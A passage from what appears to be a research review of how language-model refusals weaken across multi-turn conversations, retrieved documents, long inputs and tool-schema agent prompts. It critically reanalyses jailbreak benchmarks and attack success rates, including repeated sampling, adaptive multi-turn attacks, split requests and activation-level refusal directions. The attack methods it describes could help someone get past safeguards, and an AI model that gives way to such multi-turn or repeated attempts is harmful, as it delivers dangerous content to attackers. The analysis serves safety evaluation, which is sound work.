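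The rates for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern. Several rates changed, particularly for Grok 4.3, when Jamil and Schmitt repeated an earlier round of the experiment with more uniform settings. They also used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so a finished product might do better or worse.

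### When the user has a harmless purpose

A model that gave a safe first reply and then repeated it whatever the user said would do very well in TAF-MED, but the same behaviour would be a fault if the user had a good reason for asking. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with CarryOnBench, a benchmark built from 398 requests that look harmful but come from a simulated user with a harmless purpose.

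The benchmark has 5,970 conversations of two to six turns (four to twelve messages). Zheng and colleagues chose the type of each user message in advance, such as an explanation of the purpose, a complaint about the refusal or an acknowledgement. Another model then worded the message to suit the conversation so far, so the conversations are partly scripted and partly adaptive.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the replies of 14 models for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted a score of 4 or more as harmful. They compared the first reply in each conversation with the most harmful one. When the user explained the purpose at least once, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose for every model, but by very different amounts. It rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

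Some of this rise is automatic, because the most harmful of several replies can't score lower than the first one. The conversations without an explanation, in which the user only objected, rephrased the request or said something empty, provide a comparison because they had the same mix of lengths. Averaged over the 14 models, the highest score rose by about 0.65 points without an explanation and by about 1.5 points with one, so the content of the user's messages mattered as well as their number.

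The way the user explained the purpose of a request also affected how harmful the replies were. When a message only stated the purpose, replies scored 0.32 points above the model's average for harmfulness. When the user repeated the request with the purpose built in, replies scored 0.84 points above that average. The gain in useful information was about the same in both cases.

It is unclear how many of the harmful replies were mistakes, because the simulated users were honest by design and the models had reason to give them more. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information that would have served the harmless purpose at the first turn, and between 37.0% and 75.2% after the users gave explanations. But a model can't check an explanation, and a malicious user could give the same one. The rise in harmful replies measures how much more the models disclosed in response to claims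 they couldn't verify.

### Does a refusal at the first turn protect the rest of the conversation?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a hard refusal at the first turn gives no lasting safety advantage. They sorted conversations into three groups by how useful the first reply was, from no useful information to more than half of what the model gave when it knew the purpose from the start. When the user gave explanations, all three groups ended with similar average harmfulness, between 3.0 and 3.3.

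Their regression seems to contradict this. It predicts the harmfulness of the whole conversation from the harmfulness of the first reply and the number of explanations, controlling for conversation length and differences between models. The coefficient for the first reply is 0.56 and clearly significant, so conversations that start safer tend to end safer on this measure.

The group comparison sorts conversations by how *useful* the first reply was for the harmless purpose, while the regression uses how *harmful* it was. A reply's usefulness for that purpose doesn't determine its harmfulness, so comparing groups based on usefulness can miss a relationship between early and late harmfulness.

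The way the conversation is scored also builds in some of the relationship. The conversation score is

H = max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

where h₁ is the harmfulness of the first reply. A first reply that scores 5 fixes the conversation score at 5, whatever happens afterwards.

A simple hypothetical case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the highest score among the later replies is 1 in half of the conversations and 5 in the other half, regardless of the first reply. If the first reply scores 1, the conversation score averages 3. If it scores 5, the conversation score is always 5. The slope is

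(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

This is close to the reported 0.56, even though the first reply doesn't influence the later ones in this example. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that an early refusal makes later replies safer. Regressing the highest *later* score on the first score would test that directly.

If the coefficients are in points on the harmfulness scale, they are also consistent with much of the convergence. A first reply that is one point safer would make the conversation 0.56 points safer, but each explanation would add 0.35 points of harmfulness, so two explanations would be enough to cancel the advantage.

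The comparison of groups has its own weakness, because models are more likely to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, and any later answer to one of these is likely to score high for harm. Hard refusals could have reduced the harm on those requests and still left the group with the same final average as groups that began with milder requests. To rule this out, Zheng and colleagues would have to compare different first replies to the same request.

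The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that a safe first reply is a poor guide to how a model will respond once the user offers an explanation. Nine of the 14 models gave harmful first replies to fewer than 10% of the requests. With explanations, these nine gave a harmful reply in 12.2% to 65.0% of conversations. Across all 14 models, the two rates correlate at about 0.66, so a high rate at the first turn is still a warning sign.

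### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

These tests run to six turns at most, while some real conversations last for hundreds. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

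This is valuable evidence because OpenAI can observe long conversations that outside researchers can't. But the statement included no rates and did not establish whether length itself was the cause, since long conversations about suicide differ from short ones in many other ways.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI described a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. It also reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor in long conversations asking for self-harm instructions, and that its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

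OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the testing in more detail. For sensitive subjects, the test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models, whereas most conversations in TAF-MED began with a safe reply. These are the shares of replies without disallowed content for the models that power ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

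| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The October update greatly improved results on the last two subjects, and GPT-5.1 Instant then lost a small part of that gain. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't isolate the effect of conversation length, because there are no matching results for short conversations on the same subjects. A model could improve on this test by becoming safer in general.

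OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after a further update, safe responses in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before the update. If 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate of safe responses for suicide and self-harm was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, the models were failing on at least a third of the suicide and self-harm cases some months after OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on a different set of conversations. Measured reliability in long conversations evidently depends a great deal on which conversations the developer tests.

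The May 2026 update also dealt with signs of danger spread over separate conversations, where the model normally does not see the earlier messages. OpenAI gave the model short notes on earlier safety concerns and reported that GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

### Longer conversations also contain more replies

In an independent experiment, *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) set the maximum length of conversations at five, six or seven turns. A small Mistral model played the user in 6,300 conversations with seven models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated. The *defect rate*, the share of conversations with at least one harmful turn, was 5.7% with a maximum of five turns, 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven. The difference between five and seven turns was statistically significant.

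Jindal and colleagues describe this as a steady decline in safety. But the defect rate is an any-turn rate, so it would be expected to rise even if the model was equally safe at every turn. If each turn has the same independent chance p of being harmful, the share of conversations of n turns with at least one harmful turn is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 5.7% over five turns means p is about 1.2%. The formula then predicts 6.8% for six turns and 7.9% for seven, almost exactly what Jindal and colleagues measured.

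The overall increase is therefore not evidence that refusal weakened from one turn to the next. It doesn't prove that the risk was constant either, because each rate is based on about 2,100 conversations and has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, and some conversations may have ended before the maximum length. Jindal and colleagues mention additional opportunities and the greater subtlety that a longer conversation allows as possible explanations.

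The results by model family show that refusals and failures can increase together.

| Models | Defect rate at 5, 6 and 7 turns | Refusal rate at 5, 6 and 7 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.4%, 3.7%, 3.5% | 49.7%, 49.2%, 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5%, 5.5%, 6.2% | 13.8%, 18.5%, 19.7% |
| Mistral | 8.2%, 9.4%, 9.5% | 15.4%, 14.6%, 15.5% |
| Phi-3 | 6.6%, 7.4%, 11.5% | 19.1%, 20.2%, 24.6% |

When conversations went from five turns to seven, the share that were harmful rose from 6.6% to 11.5% for the Phi-3 models, and the share containing a refusal rose too. Jindal and colleagues explain that these models refused early in a conversation but failed to refuse later. Because one conversation can contain both a refusal and a harmful reply, a higher refusal rate doesn't imply a lower rate of harm.

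If the risk per turn were constant for Phi-3, the expected defect rate at seven turns would be 9.1%, somewhat below the 11.5% observed. With about 600 conversations at each length, the gap is too small to show that these models became less safe as the conversation went on. If the chance of refusing were also constant, the expected refusal rate would be 25.7%, close to the 24.6% observed.

Jindal and colleagues also gave the simulated user different personalities, and the more extraverted ones similarly received both more refusals (28.6% against 26.3%) and more harmful replies (7.5% against 5.9%). The simulated user adapted to the replies it received, so allowing longer conversations gave it more replies to collect and more chances to change its approach after a refusal.

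## How much of the multi-turn effect comes from extra attempts?

A user who can reply to each refusal may make several attempts at the same harmful goal in one conversation. Many studies compare the result with single prompts that got one reply each. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, but the tests that produced the largest figures can't show how much.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

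In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and connects the findings to one of those products in its summary. The conclusion that models need outside protection serves Cisco's commercial interest, which is a reason to check the method closely.

Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, in which an attacker adapted its messages to the model's replies. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

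| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
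| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Five of these did worse in the multi-turn test, and the other three, all from Amazon, did better. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by about half and its single-turn rate by less than a third. This comparison is easier to interpret than the one between formats because Cisco says it tested both settings with the same prompts in the same testing system. But it covers only one model, and Latif and colleagues found that reasoning made small Qwen3 models less safe on single requests, so the benefit isn't general.

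Attack success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's approach. Average success rates for the five kinds of approach ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, while the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points for each kind.

### The two tests differ in more than length

Conley and Chang don't say whether the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks pursued the same goals. Cisco's summary mentions "the same prompt banks", but the phrase refers to prompts shared across models, not across the two tests. Many of the single prompts also used prepared manipulations, such as impersonation or paraphrase, and Cisco chose the prompts partly for their high success rates. The single-turn figures therefore don't measure how often a model answers a harmful question asked directly.

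The units also differ, since a single-turn trial is one prompt with one reply, while a multi-turn trial is an attack that can contain many replies. Conley and Chang count 1,456 "conversations", about 97 per model, with about 4.8 attacks in each. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study of open models, used 96 goals and five kinds of approach. If the 2026 test followed the same design, each "conversation" would be one goal and each attack one approach to it. The share of goals reached by at least one approach would then be higher than the published rates.

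Conley and Chang took their success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and they don't name the judge for either test. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already outdated, both wrote the attacker's messages and scored the replies in the multi-turn test.

The 2025 conversations averaged between five and ten turns. The 2026 report doesn't state a limit on turns or retries, so we can't tell how many attempts an attacker had against GPT-5.4, or whether that number was the same for every model.

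### What repetition alone could produce

The formula that reproduced the rising defect rates in Jindal and colleagues' longer conversations, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, applies equally to k independent attempts that each have the same chance p of success. With p = 2.7% and ten attempts, it gives

1 − 0.973¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

So a model that failed on 2.7% of single prompts could fail on 24% of conversations without becoming any less likely to refuse each attempt. This illustration comes very close to GPT-5.4's numbers, but it doesn't explain Cisco's result, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and the two tests may have had different goals.

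The formula can also be solved for the number of independent attempts that would turn a single-turn rate S into a multi-turn rate M:

k = ln(1 − M) / ln(1 − S)

This gives about 10 attempts for GPT-5.4, 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 5 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Grok 4.1 Fast it gives 5 with reasoning off and 2 with reasoning on. A fairly small number of repeated attempts could therefore produce increases of this size, but the number differs between models.

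For Nova 2 Lite, the formula gives 0.2 attempts, which makes no sense. More attempts at the same goal can't reduce the chance of reaching it at least once, so the tests must have differed in some other way. The prepared single prompts may have exploited a weakness that the multi-turn attacker seldom found.

Differences between requests also matter. Suppose that 10% of requests succeed 27% of the time and the rest never do. The average for one attempt is still 2.7%, but ten attempts reach only

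0.10 × (1 − 0.73¹⁰) ≈ 9.6%

of the requests. If 2.7% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, nine more attempts add nothing. For independent attempts with a given average success rate, the total is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed. The 24% is therefore a maximum for this kind of repetition.

That maximum helps to interpret the 2025 results from Chang and colleagues at Cisco. Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 12.70% of the time with single prompts and 86.18% with conversations, but ten independent attempts at 12.70% would reach at most 74%. Four of the eight models tested would have needed more than ten attempts to match their conversation rates. If the two tests were comparable and conversations rarely exceeded ten turns, repetition couldn't explain the whole increase for these four models. However, the researchers drew the single prompts at random from a private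 database and used a separate list of goals for the conversations, so we can't assume the tests were comparable.

Attempts within a conversation also affect one another. An attacker can learn from a refusal and write a better message, which raises the chance of success. But the refusal stays in the model's input, where it might make another refusal more likely. The true rate could therefore be above or below what the formula predicts.

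### Asking the same question again

Repeating the same prompt in separate conversations directly measures the effect of extra attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did this with 50 harmful requests and Llama 2 7B, an outdated 2023 model, without using any attack. None of the requests succeeded with one reply each, but with 100 replies each, a Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of them.

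An informal manual check found a success rate of about 42%. A simpler method, which counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because it included incoherent replies.

If the requests had all been equally likely to succeed, a rate of 50% after 100 replies would mean a chance of about 0.7% per reply. In a test that drew one reply for each of the 50 requests, there would then be about a 71% chance that the model refused them all, even though it would comply with about half of them if each were tried 100 times.

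In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared repeating a request with more elaborate attacks. They drew 50 replies to each of 160 requests from Llama 2 7B, at a setting that made its output highly random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reported success rates of 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others.

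The judges in the two studies weren't identical, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful. The earlier study had a success rate of 31% with one reply to each request. If every request had a 31% chance per attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would almost always succeed. But about one request in six never succeeded, which suggests that the chances differed greatly between requests, although the two tests also used different settings.

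In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's output and drew 49 replies per request at each setting. The average success rate for one reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. The share of requests with at least one success rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Two models with the same average success rate for one reply could therefore have very different rates after many attempts.

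These experiments show that repetition can be as effective as some elaborate attacks, at least against an old model. They don't show how much repetition contributes to the results for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Chang and colleagues listed tests of repeated single prompts as future work, and Conley and Chang don't report any such tests.

### Budgets and judges in multi-turn tests

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between multi-turn attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attack methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They first allowed each method up to 50 exchanges with the model per request, and then no more than ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared the success rates from each method's own judge with the rates when three judges had to agree.

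These are the shares of requests for which each method succeeded against GPT-5, a 2025 model.

| Attack method | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10, own judge | Up to 50, three judges agree | Up to 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
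| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With the smaller budget, CoA fell from first place to third and its rate dropped from 81.1% to 11.3%, although the model and the requests were the same. Crescendo, which relies on gradual escalation, rose from last place to second with no drop in its rate. The three methods whose rates fell by 20 points or more can all backtrack, restart or switch approach when an attempt fails, so they benefit most from extra exchanges.

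For CoA and FITD, the choice of judge mattered even more than the budget. But the rates with three judges may be too low if an attack stopped once its own judge scored it as a success. A lenient judge could then stop an attack a few turns before it would have produced clearly harmful content.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways to use repeated runs. One repeated the same general approach with random variation, and the other worked through a list of different approaches. The first succeeded sooner, but the two eventually reached similar success rates. Much of the benefit of having many approaches may therefore come from having many runs.

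The benchmark compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, so it can't show whether they work better than repeated single prompts. Its results do show that a multi-turn success rate means little unless the reader also knows the budget and the judge used to measure it.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many replies can also multiply a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful and checks each reply separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe replies is

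1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

This error rate is hypothetical, but the result is slightly larger than the whole increase Cisco reported for Claude Opus 4.5. With one reply per prompt, the same judge would add at most one percentage point.

### Separating repetition, adaptation and history

A fair comparison would use the same goals throughout and allow the same number of replies from the model in each format. Suppose that S₁ is the share of goals reached with one reply to a single prompt, and that the other three rates each allow k replies:

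- **Sₖ:** the attacker sends the same prompt k times, each time in a new conversation.
- **Fₖ:** the attacker reads each reply and revises the prompt, but still starts a new conversation every time.
- **Mₖ:** the attacker adapts over k turns of one conversation, and the model sees everything that came before.

The total increase is then

Mₖ − S₁ = (Sₖ − S₁) + (Fₖ − Sₖ) + (Mₖ − Fₖ)

The first term is the effect of repetition, the second is the effect of the attacker learning from the replies, and the third is the effect of the conversation history. Only the third measures whether a model refuses less because of what is already in the conversation. It could be negative, since a conversation may use several turns before it reaches the harmful request, and an earlier refusal may make the model more likely to refuse again. Training on multi-turn failures most directly targets this third effect.

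Cisco's figures give, at best, S₁ and Mₖ, and the two may cover different goals. Broomfield and colleagues kept the user's text the same across formats, so the attacker could not adapt, and found little difference on average.

The other conditions need to match as well. The same judge should label every reply without knowing the format, and people should check its errors separately for single prompts and conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues show why overall accuracy isn't enough. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

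TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of errors.

Researchers should also choose the budgets in advance and report results for a series of them, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends, because which attack looks stronger can depend on the budget. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, another 2023 model, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that places it in a fictional setting. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it had up to 25 replies per request and the fictional method had one. With up to five replies each, the fictional method led by 66% to 16%, though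 this change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a similar reversal against GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt.

Methods that use the same number of replies can still use different amounts of compute, because some use other models to write or score prompts and some produce much longer replies.

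Several studies have met part of this standard. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt each, and found that conversations succeeded more often. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation still produces six replies, and the single prompts came from a different attack method. The paper's closer analysis looks at the categories in which single prompts had succeeded least often, where chance alone would make some increase likely.

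*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly matches the number of calls to the tested model. In one of its single-turn baselines, the attacker can revise its prompt over five calls, but the model sees none of the earlier attempts. This setup is close to Fₖ. According to *M2S* (2025), human experts in 2024 succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench requests over several turns, while automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates against strong defences.

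In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure the success of single-turn and multi-turn methods against the number of different queries sent to the model. Which format did better depended on the task and the model, and the multi-turn methods found some failures that the single-turn ones missed. Only one of the three tasks involves harmful requests. On that task, methods that learned from the model's replies reached an average success rate of 77% after a few thousand queries, far more than one conversation would contain.

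For someone deploying a model, the total risk may matter more than its causes. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that real attackers don't stop at the first refusal, so single-turn scores measure a situation that attackers avoid. That is a good reason to test with many attempts, but an attacker can also ask the same question again in a new conversation. A developer who tests only long conversations could miss this easier way to get the same answer.

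## Why does refusal weaken in these formats?

No single explanation fits all the results. With retrieval, the content of the documents usually matters more than their length or presence. But long text of almost any kind seems to weaken refusal in some models, and so does the notation that describes an agent's tools. The evidence on multi-turn conversations is more limited.

Researchers have proposed six main explanations, and more than one can be true. Under the distribution-shift hypothesis, refusal weakens because the format is unfamiliar, as developers taught refusal mostly on short questions. A simpler explanation is that a harmful sentence has less influence when thousands of other words surround it. Related text may also bring out harmful knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold, and the documents may supply the answer directly. A model may be less likely to stop once it has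 taken a step towards a harmful goal. Finally, when a user spreads a request over several messages, each message may look harmless on its own.

| Explanation | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | Any documents or extra turns weaken refusal, whatever their content | All eleven of Takehi and colleagues' models refused less with tools | Random documents led to the safest replies in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment |
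| Length | Refusal falls steadily as the input grows | Takehi and colleagues saw more failures after more tool calls | Ten documents at each of four steps did little more harm than one in a test by Yu and colleagues |
| Topic calls up stored knowledge | Related documents weaken refusal even without the answer | Pages opposing the harmful act raised harmfulness in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, but off-topic pages did not | On-topic documents had a clear effect in only one of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models |
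| Answer in the input | Harm rises mainly when the documents contain the answer | Answer-bearing documents did the most harm in all five of those models | Some harmful replies contained details that were not in the documents |
| Commitment | A page does more harm if the model fetched it for the harmful request | This was true of seven of eight open models | DeepSeek-V3 did the opposite, and the order of the input could also explain the difference |
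| Dispersed intent | Splitting a request weakens refusal, and rejoining it restores refusal | Jamil and Schmitt's follow-ups, many of them acceptable alone, often drew unsafe guidance | Broomfield and colleagues found little average change when they split the same text |

There must be at least two reasons why refusal weakens in these formats. Dispersed intent cannot explain the retrieval results, because the harmful request stays whole in those experiments, and commitment cannot explain the results of a fixed pipeline, where the model takes no step before it answers.

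### Irrelevant documents are an imperfect test

Random documents make the format unfamiliar and the input longer, just as relevant ones do, so the safe replies that followed them count against format alone and length alone. But the models could also decline for lack of information, and a simple calculation shows how much that could hide. Let *a* be the chance that a model refuses because the request is harmful, and *b* the chance that it otherwise declines for lack of information. The unsafe-response rate is then

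U = (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests without documents, so that *a* = 0.9, and *b* = 0. Its unsafe rate is 10%. Now suppose adding documents of any kind cuts *a* to 0.5. With random documents, *b* might be 0.9, and the unsafe rate would be 5%. With a document that contains the answer, *b* would be close to 0, and the unsafe rate would be close to 50%.

In this example the format has badly damaged refusal, yet the model appears safer with random documents than with none. Indira Saravanan and Fraser observed roughly the same pattern across conditions. Their results therefore show that irrelevant text is not enough to produce harmful answers under that instruction, but they do not show that it leaves refusal intact.

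Relevant web text can make responses more harmful even when the input is not long. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues replaced the full web pages with summaries, and the mean harmfulness score, on a scale of 1 to 5, was still 0.58 points higher than with no page. When they instead supplied only the passages that best matched the harmful request, the score was 0.88 points higher than with no page.

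Fetching a page together with the harmful request, instead of in an earlier turn, added 0.22 points when the page was relevant and 0.12 when it was off-topic. Commitment, or the order of the input, thus seems to matter somewhat even when the page does not call up related knowledge.

### Long inputs weaken some models more than others

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of length more directly, with a benchmark of 1,543 tasks. Crowd workers searched the web for documents on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions for them that were likely to produce an unsafe response. The documents average 5,424 words per task. The 16 models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are now outdated.

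Every model was less safe with the documents than with the instruction alone. The share of safe results fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The scoring exaggerates these declines. Each model answered every long task twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once after them, and the task counted as safe only if both replies were safe. The short version required only one safe reply. If a model kept its short-input safety rate *p* in both positions, the share of tasks with two safe replies could fall as low as 2p − 1. For Claude 3.5 Haiku that minimum is 79.8%, so the scoring could account for most of its decline. For Llama-3.1-8B the minimum is 48.4%, far above the measured 13.4%, so the scoring cannot account for most of its decline.

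To separate the effect of content from that of length, Lu, Cheng and colleagues took 400 tasks and paired each instruction with three inputs of equal length: the original documents, documents about a different kind of harm, and random words. All four models in this test were least safe with the original documents, and the other two inputs gave similar results. The choice of input made a large difference to the GPT-4o models but relatively little to the Llama 3.1 models.

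They then varied the input length for 200 tasks. They divided each set of documents into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini score the paragraphs for relevance, and built inputs of increasing length from the most relevant ones. The two GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the input grew.

This is the best evidence here for an effect of length, but it applies only to the Llama models. Because the most relevant paragraphs came first, each addition made the input less relevant on average, so a rise in average relevance can't explain the decline. But the total amount of related material did increase, and so did the chance of including something useful for the harmful task.

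Llama-3.1-8B behaved very differently in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, where on-topic documents did not make it more harmful. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the on-topic articles in their sample record are about as long as an average *LongSafety* input.

The tasks are a more likely reason. In Lu, Cheng and colleagues' study, workers wrote instructions to suit the documents, so the documents probably contained more of what each task required. Many of the tasks also asked for something other than an answer to a question. Across the 16 models, results were safe for 46.3% of the long question-answering tasks, but for less than 30% of those that involved writing, brainstorming, summarising or rewriting. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only questions, and their models could decline by saying that the documents did not contain an answer.

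### Measuring refusal inside the model

A reply shows whether a model refused but not how close it came to refusing. Researchers can look for a more sensitive measure in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes as it reads a text. Harmful and harmless requests produce somewhat different activations, and the difference between their averages gives a direction:

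r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Here *h* is the activation at the last token of the input. To score a new input, researchers project its activation onto this direction:

s = (h · r) / |r|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |r| is the length of *r*. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0). A new input with the activation (2.5, 7) would score 2.5. The 7 would have no effect because the two averages are the same in that position.

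Earlier research found that adding this direction to a model's activations can produce refusals and removing it can suppress them, hence the name *refusal direction*. But comparing harmful and harmless requests could partly capture whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it will refuse. Other researchers compare refused requests with answered ones to measure refusal more directly.

### The notation of tool descriptions

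In *Tool Specifications Matter* (July 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used the refusal direction to find out which part of an agent's input weakens refusal. They took 400 harmful requests that involve tools and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 change each one as little as possible to make it harmless. They computed the direction from 70% of the resulting harmful-harmless pairs, using ordinary chat inputs, and tested it on the rest.

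An agent's input has three parts that a chat input lacks: a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and *tool specifications*, which list each tool's name, purpose and settings. Developers usually write the specifications in a schema, a fixed format of brackets and named fields that software can read. Pan and colleagues added the three parts one after another and measured how well the refusal direction still separated harmful from harmless requests.

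Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat with role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
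| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schema kept, but with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Adding the tool specifications, the last step, lowered the score most in every model. The average drop from this step was 0.10, about three quarters of the total. Pan and colleagues give 0.136 for this step, but that is the average drop from the chat input to the complete agent input. Padding the chat input to the same length lowered the score by only about 0.02 on average, so length explains little of the change.

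The specifications' notation mattered more than the information in them. Rewriting them as plain text, with the same tools and settings, brought the scores almost back to their level before the specifications were added. Keeping the schema but replacing its words with invented ones barely helped.

Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour changed along with its activations. It refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Its activations as an agent still partly separated harmful from harmless requests. When Pan and colleagues computed a new direction from agent inputs, the AUROC on those inputs was 0.834, so about half of the fall from 0.927 to 0.740 came from using a direction learned in chat. This could be what mismatched generalisation looks like in the activations, with the model still representing much of the relevant difference but partly in a form that the refusal learned in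 chat doesn't use.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with action, so the notation becomes a cue to act. On this account, the model is very familiar with the format, but its refusal training does not include it. Yu and colleagues had similarly attributed the fall in their search agents' refusals to instructions such as "search the web" that direct the model towards completing a task.

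### Editing the activations

A weaker refusal signal could accompany unsafe behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, Pan and colleagues computed a *schema direction*, the average change in activations when the same tool specifications appear in a schema instead of plain text. For harmful requests, this direction pointed away from the refusal direction in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then subtracted the schema direction from the model's activations while the model wrote its reply, without changing the input.

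| Result | No edit | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Carried out the harmful task | 95.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Invalid output | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

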